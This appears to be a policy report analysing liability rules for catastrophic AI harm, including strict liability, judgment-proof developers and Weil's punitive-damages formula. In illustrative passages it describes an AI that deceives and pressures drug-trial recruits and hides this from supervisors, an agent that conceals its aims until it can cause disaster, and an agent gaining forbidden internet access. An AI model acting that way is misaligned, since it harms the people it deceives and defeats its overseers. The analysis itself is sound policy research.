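A threshold for harm creates a sudden jump in what a careful developer owes. Under the model bill, ordinary law would govern an accident that did $900 million of property damage, so a developer that had taken reasonable care might pay nothing. If the damage were $1.1 billion, the developer would owe all of it. A precaution that reduced the damage from $1.1 billion to $900 million could therefore save the developer $1.1 billion while preventing only $200 million of harm, whereas one that reduced it from $900 million to $100 million would prevent four times as much harm and might save the developer nothing.

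The jump matters little for the $100 billion loss in the worked example, which is far above the threshold. It matters more if companies learn to prevent disasters by studying smaller accidents, because the bill gives them no extra reason to prevent the smaller ones.

Adding up deaths over a year could also make the bill apply to a service because it is popular, even if each use is very safe. A developer with a billion users would reach the threshold of 100 deaths if its models caused the death of one user in 10 million. A medical chatbot might cause that many deaths through plausible but mistaken diagnoses while saving thousands of other people. Families might also have to wait to learn which rule governed their claims, since the hundredth death could change the rule for the previous 99.

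The bill also has a computing threshold, which limits it to developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The number is in brackets so that each state can choose its own. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes the threshold as applying to models, but in the bill it applies to developers. Once a company has crossed it, the bill also covers the company's smaller models if they are general enough and capable of causing a catastrophe. This prevents a large developer from escaping liability by training its next model with slightly less computing power. A new company could still stay just below the threshold, and better training methods might let it build an equally dangerous model without crossing it.

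Companies would have less incentive to stay just below the threshold for strict liability if the rules tightened gradually. The Future of Life Institute (2024) proposed strict liability for the most advanced systems and a presumption of negligence for somewhat less capable ones, so a company just below the top tier would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. The same approach could apply to the size of the harm, with strict liability for the largest harms and a presumption of negligence for somewhat smaller ones.

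### Deployers and their care

The model bill exempts deployers, users, cloud providers and most companies that build products on someone else's model. They remain liable under other laws, including for negligence. The institute argues that smaller businesses can do little to test or fix the underlying model, yet developers use contracts to make them pay for its failures. The bill would void such contracts.

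The exemption probably makes little difference when the deployer is small and the possible loss is very large, because a deployer worth $500 million would not spend $5 million a year to restrict its agent's access even if it were liable. The developer might require the restriction instead. If the restriction halved the remaining 1-in-5,000 chance of disaster, a developer that expected to pay the full $100 billion would reduce its expected liability by $10 million a year. It could make the restriction a condition of service and still come out ahead if it cut its price by $5 million a year to keep the customer.

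This depends on the developer being able to check what its customers do. The developer may see the requests an agent sends to its servers but not the permissions a power company has given the agent internally. The exemption is also a bigger problem when the deployer is rich. If victims can collect from the developer without proving fault, they have less reason to investigate a careless bank or power company that could have paid a large share. The bill lets a developer recover money from other developers but has no similar provision for recovering it from careless deployers.

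The Future of Life Institute's (2026) companion bill on product liability would instead let victims hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with each one's share depending on its contribution to the harm. The bill keeps more pressure on deployers but requires victims to prove that the model was defective.

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes instead that whoever runs a model be liable for its actions as if they were their own. If Google ran a Chinese company's open model on its own hardware, for example, Google would be responsible. The rule puts liability on the party that can switch the agent off, but that party may have almost no money to pay for a rare disaster. One commenter points out that individuals could protect their own assets by setting up a limited company to run the model.

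### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that others can run and modify it. The developer can then no longer monitor the model, suspend dangerous users or correct a fault in every copy, and people can often remove its safeguards. Under the model bill, the developer would remain strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from modified versions. A company that removed the safeguards would be exempt from the bill unless it was itself a frontier developer.

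Developers therefore have to answer for much that they cannot control after release. Before release, they can test how easily someone could remove the safeguards, give the model to trusted researchers first, or keep the weights private. Strict liability would make them weigh the possible harm when deciding whether and how to release the model. It would also make them ignore many of the benefits to others, such as independent safety research, more competition and better tools for defending computers.

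The requirement that harm be foreseeable brings back some of the uncertainty of negligence law. A court might have to decide in 2031 whether a developer could have foreseen in 2027 how people would combine its model with newer tools. The five-year limit is also an arbitrary measure of danger, since a downloaded copy still works after five years and may become cheaper to run.

Strict liability could even encourage a developer to publish a model's weights. Ramakrishnan observes that victims of a cyberattack will often find it harder to prove which model the attacker used if the attacker ran it privately. A developer that runs the model on its own servers usually has records of its use. Suppose a model kept on the developer's servers has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing the $100 billion loss, and victims would have a 90 percent chance of proving that it did. The developer's expected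 liability is $90 million a year. If publishing the weights doubled the risk but cut the chance of proof to 30 percent, expected liability would fall to $60 million, even though expected harm would rise from $100 million to $200 million.

A negligence rule could reverse this incentive. If a court found private access reasonable and publication careless, the developer would owe nothing for keeping the weights private but would still expect to pay $60 million for publishing them. But if publication was also reasonable, the developer would owe nothing either way, and the victims would bear the whole loss.

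## Losses larger than the company can pay

A court can order a company to pay any sum, but victims cannot collect more than the company owns. Economists call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions of dollars, but the utility can lose only its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant it would reject if it had to bear the whole risk, and then spend too little on running it safely.

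### How limited assets change the decision

A company with assets A that causes harm H pays the smaller of the two, min(H, A). In the worked example, where H is $100 billion, a developer with $10 billion in assets would pay $10 billion, and its victims would receive about ten cents per dollar lost. The $60 million precaution cuts the yearly chance of disaster by 0.0008, which reduces this developer's expected liability by $8 million a year (0.0008 × $10 billion). The developer therefore declines the precaution, even though it would prevent $80 million of expected harm a year.

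Under strict liability, a developer buys the $60 million precaution only if its assets exceed $75 billion. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing, so it saves its entire expected payment, which is 0.001 times its assets. The precaution is therefore worth buying once the developer's assets exceed $60 billion, which is $60 million divided by 0.001.

| Developer's assets | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence | Rules under which it buys the $60 million precaution |
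|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $8 million | $10 million | Neither |
| $40 billion | $32 million | $40 million | Neither |
| $65 billion | $52 million | $65 million | Negligence only |
| $80 billion | $64 million | $80 million | Both |

Negligence therefore leads to more care than strict liability among developers with between $60 billion and $75 billion in assets. The range is wider for precautions that remove less of the risk. If a $30 million precaution cut the chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, a developer would need at least $60 billion in assets to have a financial reason to buy it under strict liability, but only $30 billion under negligence.

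This advantage depends on victims always being able to prove carelessness. If they had only an 80 percent chance of proving it, a careless developer would expect to pay 20 percent less, and the $60 billion threshold would rise to $75 billion, the same as under strict liability.

Neither rule does much to limit the activity of a company far below the thresholds. A developer with $10 billion expects to pay $10 million a year in damages if it takes no precautions, so it will release an agent worth $15 million a year to it, even though the agent costs society at least $80 million a year. For small companies, then, whether liability requires fault matters much less than who else might have to pay.

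### What the model assumes

Shavell assumes that an accident causes a fixed loss, that only the injurer can affect the probability of an accident, and that the injurer can lose no more than its current assets. The injurer can vary its care continuously, rather than only choosing whether to buy a single precaution. Under strict liability, an injurer with very few assets takes no care, and care then rises with assets. Under negligence, an injurer takes the same care as under strict liability until it has enough assets to make full compliance worthwhile, at which point its care jumps to the efficient level.

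Shavell also treats care as effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that if care costs money, strict liability can lead to more care than negligence. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, concludes that either rule may do better. One reason the difference matters is that a company bankrupted by a disaster would have lost its safety budget anyway, so spending that money on safety costs it slightly less than the full amount. This discount is tiny for rare disasters. In the worked example, it lowers the threshold under strict liability by about $15 million out of $75 billion, so negligence still does better.

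A more serious limitation is that many precautions reduce the size of a disaster instead of its probability. An automatic cut-off might stop a runaway agent after it has done $20 billion of damage rather than $100 billion. If the disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the cut-off would prevent $80 million of expected harm a year, as much as the original precaution does. But a developer with $10 billion would go bankrupt either way, so the cut-off would save it no money.

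### Evidence from pollution

The best evidence that companies respond to limits on their liability comes from a 1998 US Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*. The case concerned Superfund, the law that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Before the decision, federal appeals courts in some parts of the country had held a parent company responsible for a subsidiary's site if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. Elsewhere, a parent was usually not liable unless it had abused the corporate form, for instance through fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself.

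Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the decision as a natural experiment, following plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. About half the plants were in regions where the decision gave parents new protection, and the rest were in regions where little changed. They compared plants with the same parent, and plants using the same chemicals, so a bad year for one company or a new use for one chemical should not distort the result.

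Plants in the affected regions increased toxic releases into the ground by 5 to 9 percent over the next five years, relative to the others. They also cut pollution-reducing changes to equipment and production processes by 15 to 17 percent. Output and employment did not change detectably, which suggests that the plants were taking less care rather than just producing more. The increase in releases was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts, as the judgment-proof model predicts. It was also larger where executives' pay rewarded them for taking risks with the share price.

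An increase of 5 to 9 percent is small compared with the all-or-nothing choice in the worked example. But other environmental laws still applied to these plants, and an average Superfund clean-up cost $43 million, which many parent companies could easily afford. The incentive to use a subsidiary to avoid liability should be stronger when the possible loss is thousands of times larger. The study can't be used to estimate how much stronger, because nobody has observed enough disasters of that size.

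Companies can also move a dangerous activity out of the group. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to a small firm owned by two former Allied employees, but kept supplying the raw materials and buying the product. Pesticide dust covered the firm's floor, and fumes from the plant sometimes stopped traffic nearby. Regulators fined the firm $3.8 million, which it never paid because by then it was worth $32, according to Alberini and Austin (1999) in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*.

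Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same pattern across the American economy by studying the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980. They focused on hazards such as workplace carcinogens, which cause large damages that appear years later, so companies have plenty of time to reorganize. They linked changes in liability rules to substantial changes in the number of small corporations entering risky industries.

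Alberini and Austin found more mixed results when they compared chemical spills across American states from 1987 to 1995, a period in which the number of states with strict liability for clean-up costs rose from 27 to 40. A simple comparison did not show that strict liability helped, but it did appear to make spills less severe once they accounted for states with worse spills being more likely to adopt it. They also found signs that riskier work had moved to small firms. A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* concludes more cautiously that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes but had not necessarily become more numerous. These results suggest that strict liability can improve safety overall while shifting some of the risk to companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause.

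Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas rule that made it harder for oil and gas drillers to escape liability through bankruptcy. After the rule took effect in 2001, violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers but not among large ones, and the small drillers with the worst records left the market, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Well owners can also sell a liability before it falls due. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that wells earning little revenue are especially likely to pass to companies with lower revenue, and that the new owners are less likely to seal them. An AI company could similarly sell an ageing agent business, with its customers and unfixed flaws, to a buyer with almost no assets.

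### Which AI companies could pay

In a 2025 article, Trout considers which leading developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, so any of them could have paid. Smaller developers such as Mistral, valued at about $6 billion, could not.

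OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to classify. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, but one report estimated that it had lost $5 billion the year before, and much of what it owned was software and staff expertise, which victims cannot easily seize or sell. Staff can also leave for a competitor. Trout thought both companies might be able to raise the money from investors, unless the disaster frightened investors away. Valuations in this industry can change several-fold in a year, and even a current valuation is a poor guide to what victims could collect, because the disaster that created the debt might also destroy the business.

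Trout considered xAI, then a separate company, better able to pay, partly because it was backed by Elon Musk, the world's richest man. But shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts, however wealthy they are, so Musk's backing would help victims only if he chose to provide the money.

From this survey, Trout concludes that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main problem, a change from his earlier work. This conclusion depends heavily on the $20 billion test. A developer that could pay exactly $20 billion would save only $16 million a year by taking the precaution in the worked example, so it would decline. The largest technology companies could pay for the $100 billion disaster, but none has enough net assets to cover a $1 trillion disaster. Trout's argument is sound for losses that insurers could cover, but this report's central case is a loss several times larger.

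A rich developer can also limit its liability by moving risky work into a subsidiary with fewer assets. Suppose a company worth $200 billion moves its agent business into a subsidiary worth $2 billion. If victims can sue only the subsidiary, the precaution's value to the group falls from $80 million a year to $1.6 million. The parent would remain liable for its own conduct, so this protects it only if the subsidiary really does the dangerous work. If the parent trained the model, victims might still be able to sue it as the maker of a defective product.

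Many deployers are small companies. A company can run a thousand agents on a rented model and rented computers while owning almost nothing, whereas an oil refiner must own a refinery, which victims can force it to sell. The worst risks may therefore end up with deployers that have few assets, unless the developer is also liable.

### The race for market share

Owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its present assets. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric that includes this motive to survive, which the basic judgment-proof model leaves out. In their model, a company may take even more care than is best for society if the main threat to its survival is a lawsuit, but it takes less care than the basic model predicts if the main threat is poor sales.

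In the worked example, suppose the developer has $10 billion in assets and its owners think the business is worth $80 billion. If the disaster would wipe out the business, the owners stand to lose $80 billion, so the precaution saves them an average of $64 million a year and they buy it. But suppose the precaution also slows the company down, raising its yearly chance of losing out to competitors and failing by 1 in 1,000. That costs the owners another $80 million a year on average, which is more than the $64 million they save.

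A higher valuation would not help, because the owners would have more to lose from commercial failure as well as from disaster. They will reject any precaution that raises the chance of commercial failure by more than it lowers the chance of disaster, however much the company is worth.

Trout argues that leading developers are in this position. Competition rewards them for fixing problems that customers notice, such as a chatbot inventing facts, but not for making a very rare disaster even rarer, which customers cannot notice. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports of companies rushing tests for dangerous capabilities and OpenAI's decision to disband the team working on controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence doesn't prove that competition is the cause, since overconfident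 founders might behave the same way without rivals. But it fits the model better than it fits the view that large companies with much to lose will be careful.

### Expecting a rescue

A developer may also take less care because it expects the government to step in, a problem economists call charity hazard. Trout gives two conditions for it to arise in AI: the disaster must be big enough to force an emergency response, and the government must consider the industry too important to the economy or national security to let it fail. Many of the AI disasters people fear would meet the first condition, and Trout thinks the second is becoming more likely.

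Even a small chance that the government would pay a developer's damages can change whether the developer takes a precaution. Under strict liability, a developer with $90 billion in assets saves $72 million a year by taking the precaution. If it thinks the chance of a government rescue is more than one in six, the saving falls below the precaution's $60 million cost, and the developer declines to take it.

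Public help for victims need not have this effect, because a government can pay for emergency services and compensation at once and then recover the money from the company. Trout's brief look at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggests that the companies responsible received little charity, although they relied on public emergency services. A company that expects to be rescued may also be mistaken. After the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, a public and regulatory backlash badly hurt the American nuclear industry's profits. An AI developer that expected a similar backlash would have more reason to guard against accidents, including those at its competitors.

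### Losses that no court would survive to award

Some AI researchers and executives think advanced AI could kill everyone. No court would exist afterwards to award damages, so a developer's expected legal payment for such a disaster is zero, whatever it owns and whichever liability rule applies. The same is true of a disaster that left people alive but destroyed the legal system. The developer's owners and staff would suffer too, which gives them a personal reason to prevent such disasters, but they would bear only a tiny fraction of the total harm.

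Liability can still help indirectly. Trout expects measures against lesser catastrophes to reduce the risk of extinction too, to the extent that the two risks are correlated. For example, tighter limits on what an agent can access might prevent both an attack on a payment network and something far worse. But a precaution that helps only against the worst case would not reduce the damages the developer has to pay.

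### Requiring companies to hold enough assets

The most direct remedy is to forbid companies from running dangerous systems unless they own enough to pay for an accident. If every developer had to own at least $75 billion, plus a margin, every permitted developer in the worked example would buy the precaution under strict liability.

The requirement would also exclude companies that should be allowed to operate. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm but whose expected harm is only about $100,000. A sensible rule would admit any owner willing to pay the $100,000, but a $2 million asset requirement would exclude many of them. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds the same trade-off between better incentives and lost activity. The gap between expected and possible harm is much wider for AI. In the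 worked example, the expected harm after the precaution is $20 million a year. Many companies could pay that, but very few have $75 billion in assets.

Holding the money could be expensive too. If $75 billion in safe, easily sold investments earned one percentage point less than the developer's other projects, the requirement would cost the developer $750 million a year. The precaution's net benefit to society is $20 million a year. The reserve would also encourage other precautions, but they would need to be very valuable to justify the cost. A lower requirement might be better, because it would still lead developers to buy cheaper precautions.

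Evans and Gilpatric favour minimum asset requirements as a remedy for companies under financial strain. Trout objects that a company close to the minimum would be more likely to have to close, which could make it more desperate. He also doubts that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, or Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion. In the worked example, $80 billion would be enough to change the decision of a developer that considered only damages. If Trout is right about the two men, the race for market share influences them more than damages do, and a reserve would mainly improve compensation for victims.

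A law could instead require companies to insure against losses larger than they can pay. Companies would then pay for the expected harm through yearly premiums, without needing to have the full amount themselves.

### Making parents and shareholders pay

Extending liability to a parent company costs much less than forcing each subsidiary to hold a reserve. Shavell expects it to reduce risk if the parent has assets at stake and can control the subsidiary's actions. A technology company that owns an AI laboratory outright usually meets both conditions. The *Bestfoods* evidence supports this, since pollution rose when courts made it harder to hold parent companies liable.

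Such a rule would cover subsidiaries but not nominally independent firms like the one that made Kepone. A company could avoid it by licensing its riskiest agents to outsiders instead of running them in a subsidiary. To prevent this, the law would have to make the model's developer liable no matter who owned the business using it, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill does for catastrophic harm.

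Legislators could go further and make shareholders liable. Before the 1930s, shareholders in many American banks faced double liability. If the bank failed, they could lose their investment and also owe roughly the face value of their shares. Suppose a developer has $40 billion in assets and its shareholders must contribute up to another $40 billion after a disaster. The shareholders could then lose $80 billion in total, so the precaution saves them $64 million a year, and they have reason to make the company buy it.

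Limited liability, however, lets people invest in many companies without watching over each one or worrying about whether their fellow shareholders could pay. Akey and Appel note that these benefits largely disappear when the shareholder is a parent company, which is why courts are more willing to hold parents liable than individual investors. A large investor with a seat on a startup's board is in between. It can question the managers about safety, unlike someone who owns shares through a pension fund, so a law making shareholders liable might reasonably apply only to those above a certain size.

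Even then, shareholders who learned of a danger could sell their shares to buyers with little money before the disaster. The law would need to keep former owners liable for some years after a sale, but a flaw in a widely used model might take longer than that to cause harm.

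## Punitive damages for smaller accidents that signal a larger risk

Larger reserves and shareholder liability would leave more money to pay for a disaster after it happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which victims could never collect compensation. He proposes that courts charge a developer for that risk earlier, when its system causes a near miss, a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. The developer would pay punitive damages on top of compensation for the accident itself.

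Weil's main example is an AI system that has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. When it cannot find enough willing volunteers, it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from its supervisors. Weil supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. If the court also finds that deploying the system created $2 billion of expected catastrophic harm, it would add that amount in punitive damages, or $20 million per participant. The reasoning is that the system's dishonesty happened to come out in a drug trial, but the people who deployed it could not have been confident that the failure would be so mild.

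### The formula

In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the punitive damages in a particular case are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

| Term | Meaning | Value in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Expected harm that victims could never collect | $90 million a year |
| CP | Compensation owed to this plaintiff | $200 million |
| CT | Expected harm from all accidents small enough to compensate | $2 million a year |
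| EP / EA | How closely this accident is tied to the catastrophic risk, relative to the average for such accidents | 1 |

The developer in the worked example has $10 billion, so victims of the $100 billion disaster could never collect the other $90 billion. At a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, that leaves $90 million a year of expected harm for which the developer does not pay. Suppose its agents also have a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing a related but smaller accident, such as briefly shutting down part of a payment network, which would cost one bank $200 million. The expected harm from the smaller accident is $2 million a year, so the formula gives punitive damages of $90 million × ($200 million / $2 million), or $9 billion, which is 45 times the compensation. The award is so large because the smaller accident happens only once a century on average, so each award has to cover 100 years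 of the expected harm for which the developer would otherwise not pay.

If the $60 million precaution cuts the risks of both the smaller accident and the disaster to a fifth, the punitive award leads the developer to buy it. The developer then saves an expected $72 million a year in punitive damages, $1.6 million in compensation for the smaller accident and $8 million in what it would pay after the disaster. These savings total $81.6 million, which is more than the precaution's price. Without the award, the developer would save only $9.6 million and would not buy the precaution.

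With this near miss, a developer therefore needs about $7 billion in assets under the proposal to have a financial reason to buy the precaution, compared with about $73 billion if it pays only compensation. But the proposal has this effect only if the near miss is fairly likely. If its yearly chance were 1 in 200, the award would double to $18 billion, which the developer could not pay. The precaution would then save the developer only $48 million a year, and the developer would not buy it.

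Weil defines CT as expected harm, but later suggests that a court can estimate it from only the harm the system has actually done. After a single $200 million accident, CT would then be $200 million, and the punitive damages would fall from $9 billion to $90 million. A developer facing a 1-in-100 chance of that award would expect to pay $900,000 a year for a $90 million risk. The drug trial example has the same problem unless the accident was nearly certain to happen. For the incentive to work, a court has to estimate how likely both the smaller accident and the catastrophe were.

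### A cheap fix for the small accident

A developer can also avoid the award by preventing the smaller accident without making a disaster any less likely. Suppose a $5 million filter would stop the agents from causing the smaller accident but would not reduce the risk of the $100 billion one. The table shows yearly costs in millions of dollars, including expected harm from both accidents.

| Developer's choice | Total cost to society | Developer's cost with compensation only | Developer's cost with punitive damages |
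|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 102 | 12 | 102 |
| $60 million precaution | 80.4 | 62.4 | 80.4 |
| $5 million filter | 105 | 15 | 15 |

With punitive damages, the filter is by far the developer's cheapest choice. Once the developer has the filter, the precaution would save it only $8 million a year. Society ends up slightly worse off than if the developer had done nothing, and loses the warning that the smaller accident would have given.

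Weil acknowledges this danger in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. A company that notices a dangerous behaviour can cheaply train its model not to repeat it, but this would almost certainly not fix the underlying problem. More expensive options include retraining from an earlier version or waiting several months for better research tools. Weil wants the threat of punitive damages to strengthen the position of employees who argue for these options.

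The formula discourages fixes that only make near misses rarer in two ways. The first is that such a fix also makes each award larger. If the filter cut the chance of the smaller accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the award would rise to $90 billion, and expected punitive damages would in theory remain $90 million a year. But the developer has only $10 billion to pay with, so the filter would still save it most of that expected amount.

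The other defence is the last part of the formula, which gives more weight to accidents closely tied to the catastrophic risk. EP is an elasticity that measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when precautions reduce the plaintiff's expected harm. If precautions that halve the expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all accidents that the developer could pay for.

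Suppose the agents could cause two kinds of smaller accident, each with a 1-in-100 yearly chance of a $100 million loss, and that the elasticities for the two kinds are 0.2 and 1. The award would be $1.5 billion for the first kind and $7.5 billion for the second. If the developer used a $5 million filter to eliminate the first kind, the award for the second would rise to $9 billion. The filter would therefore save only $1 million a year in compensation, and the developer would not buy it. But if there is only one kind of smaller accident, EP and EA are the same number and the weighting has no effect. The proposal is therefore much more robust when a dangerous system can fail visibly in several ways, and at least one of those failures is hard to fix without making the system safer overall.

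### Malice or recklessness

American courts generally award punitive damages only against defendants who acted with malice or recklessness; ordinary carelessness isn't enough. Weil would remove this requirement for these cases. He argues that punitive damages are meant to correct for compensation that is too small to deter harm, which can happen regardless of the defendant's state of mind. If only one victim in 10,000 sues, for example, a company pays for very little of the harm it does, whatever its intentions.

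Polinsky and Shavell made a similar argument decades ago, and courts did not adopt it. Weil tells AXRP he does not expect courts to follow his advice either. Many lawyers think punitive damages express society's disapproval, and on that view it is unfair to impose them on a company that behaved well.

The existing rule might still cover a developer that ignored a danger it knew about. Slides on chatbot liability from George Mason University (2026) list product cases that led to punitive damages, including some in which the maker knew of an increased risk but did not study it adequately. A California jury awarded punitive damages against Meta and YouTube in a 2026 case about addictive social media design. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* attributes the award against Meta to evidence of what the company knew and the design choices it made. A plaintiff would want to show a jury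 evidence like OpenAI's early warning that an agent had gained forbidden internet access.

Pending lawsuits may produce more such evidence. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Most attention has focused on harm to children, but the states also accuse the company of failing to control systems capable of deception and unauthorised cyberattacks (International Business Times, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits From Multiple States Over Claims ChatGPT Harms Children*, 2026).

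### Constitutional limits

The social media jury awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, according to *The Verdict That Could End Social Media as We Know It*. A 45-to-1 ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be much harder to defend, because the US Supreme Court has held that the constitutional guarantee of due process limits punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it struck down a $2 million punitive award to a man whose new car had been secretly repainted, because the award was 500 times his loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected a ratio of 145 to 1 and said that few awards far above single-digit ratios would be valid.

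If courts limited punitive damages to nine times compensation, the award in the worked example would be $1.8 billion. The precaution would then save the developer $24 million a year, which is less than it costs, so the developer would not buy it. The ratio would have to be about 32 to 1 for the developer to do so.

Weil points out that some precedents support high multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, and several justices relied on the much greater harm the defendant's scheme could have done. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and explained that the potential harm it had considered in earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all of the potential harm in Weil's proposal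 would fall on people outside the lawsuit, which looks like a more serious obstacle than the ratio.

The first of Trout's four criticisms of the proposal, in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), is its novelty. Trout warns that it may violate due process and would require a major change across tort law. Weil thinks legislation would help, because companies would know in advance what they might owe. That notice might justify a higher ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, but it would not obviously allow a jury to punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit. A legislature might have more success with a civil penalty paid to the state, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

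### Estimating a disaster that did not happen

To apply the formula, a jury would need to know how likely the catastrophe was when the developer deployed the system, how large it would have been, how likely the near miss was, and how far the same precautions would have prevented both. The relevant estimate of N is the one a reasonable person would have made at that time, with the information the developer had or should have had. Experts can use the accident to decide which dangers to investigate, but it does not by itself prove that a catastrophe was likely. The jury should not reduce its estimate just because the developer has since withdrawn the system.

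Weil proposes that experts estimate N with model evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do and tends to do. For each way the system could cause a catastrophe, evaluators would use one set of tests to estimate the probability that it is able to, and another to estimate the probability that it would if it were able. Suppose they find a 1-in-50 chance each year that the agent can destroy a payment network, and a 1-in-20 chance that it would if it could. Multiplying these gives the 1-in-1,000 yearly chance in the worked example. Evidence that the system tends to deceive people, seek power or resist being shut down would also be useful.

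Estimating the elasticities would need different experiments. For example, researchers could apply several safety measures to copies of the agent and compare how much each one reduced ordinary failures with how much it reduced dangerous behaviour in simulated disasters. Weil calls for more research on these estimates and accepts that nobody can yet make them reliably.

Trout objects that courts' estimates would be improvised, would vary widely, and would not use all the available information. Trout similarly argues that, for insurers, a rare risk from a new technology is practically the same as a risk whose probability is very uncertain. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate risks, at least implicitly, and must do so earlier, whereas a jury can learn from how the system failed. He also argues that juries need not be accurate in every case, as long as their estimates are not systematically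 too high or too low.

That last reply is too optimistic when the awards are close to everything a company owns. Suppose half of all juries would put the yearly chance of the disaster at 1 in 500 and the other half at zero, so that they are right on average. The first group would award $18 billion, of which the developer could pay only $10 billion, and the second would award only compensation. The precaution would then save the developer about $49 million a year, too little for the developer to take it. Evaluations are also likely to underestimate the risk, because they leave out any route to catastrophe that nobody thought to test. Weil describes the total as a lower bound.

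A fixed formula would make awards more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson earlier suggested basing punitive damages on a checklist of features that could make an AI accident lead to human extinction, with larger awards for accidents with more of those features. Weil considers the checklist arbitrary and thinks juries would still have to make judgments, such as whether a system was partly self-improving. But he would welcome a simpler version of his own formula if its terms were easier to estimate, and a legislature could write one into law.

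Trout also doubts that such an indirect and noisy signal would make companies more careful, since they might get better value from a strong legal team. Suppose the developer in the worked example could spend $100 million after a near miss on lawyers and experts who would halve its chance of paying the punitive damages. If it planned to do this, buying the precaution would save it only about $46 million a year, so it would rely on the lawyers. Trout would instead have developers pay the government a fee in advance for the risk.

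### Catastrophes with no warning accident

The formula gives a developer almost no reason to prevent a catastrophe if no near miss is likely to come first. Trout also argues that accidents related to uninsurable risks may be hard to find, and Weil names this shortage as one of the proposal's main limits. The most worrying case is an agent capable enough to hide its aims until it can achieve them. It might behave well in every drug trial and payment network, and then cause a disaster that nobody can stop.

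Weil expects at least some dangerous systems to cause smaller accidents that reveal the danger. An agent's only goal might be to finish its drug trial, which would give it no reason to avoid being caught afterwards, or it might try to take control of other computers and fail. The proposal can work even if few such accidents happen. If the law is clear in advance, developers who believe that each dangerous system has a good chance of causing a near miss before a catastrophe may take enough care to prevent both. But a company convinced that its agents will cause no harm will ignore the threat of punitive damages, even if it is wrong.

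Punitive damages could make developers pay for the risk of human extinction, which would leave no courts to award damages afterward, but that risk is also hard to value. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million. At that figure, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would have an expected cost of $80 billion. Few developers could pay that after a near miss. In almost every state, however, damages for death do not cover the value of a person's life to that person, so a strict reading of existing law would put the damages for a sudden and painless extinction at zero. Weil would prefer legislatures to change this rule, but thinks courts would be unlikely to accept such an absurd result.

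### Hiding accidents and settling them quietly

Larger awards for near misses give developers more reason to conceal them. Ramakrishnan is especially troubled that lawsuits discourage testing and disclosure, because society relies on developers to discover new risks. Weil's proposal would worsen the problem, since a developer's own tests could become the main evidence for a $9 billion award. His standard partly addresses this by counting what the developer should have known, so a company could not avoid punitive damages by skipping tests that any reasonable developer would run. It does less to encourage unusual tests that might reveal a new kind of danger.

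A bank that loses $200 million will notice the loss, but it may agree to keep quiet about it. Weil suggests diverting part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety. Otherwise, victims would receive 46 times what they lost, which might tempt some people to get injured on purpose. But the diversion would also encourage secret settlements. If half of the $9 billion in punitive damages went to the fund, the bank would receive $4.7 billion by winning in court, while the developer would pay $9.2 billion. Both would do better by settling for $6 billion, and the fund would get nothing. To prevent this, the law could give the fund a share of any settlement.

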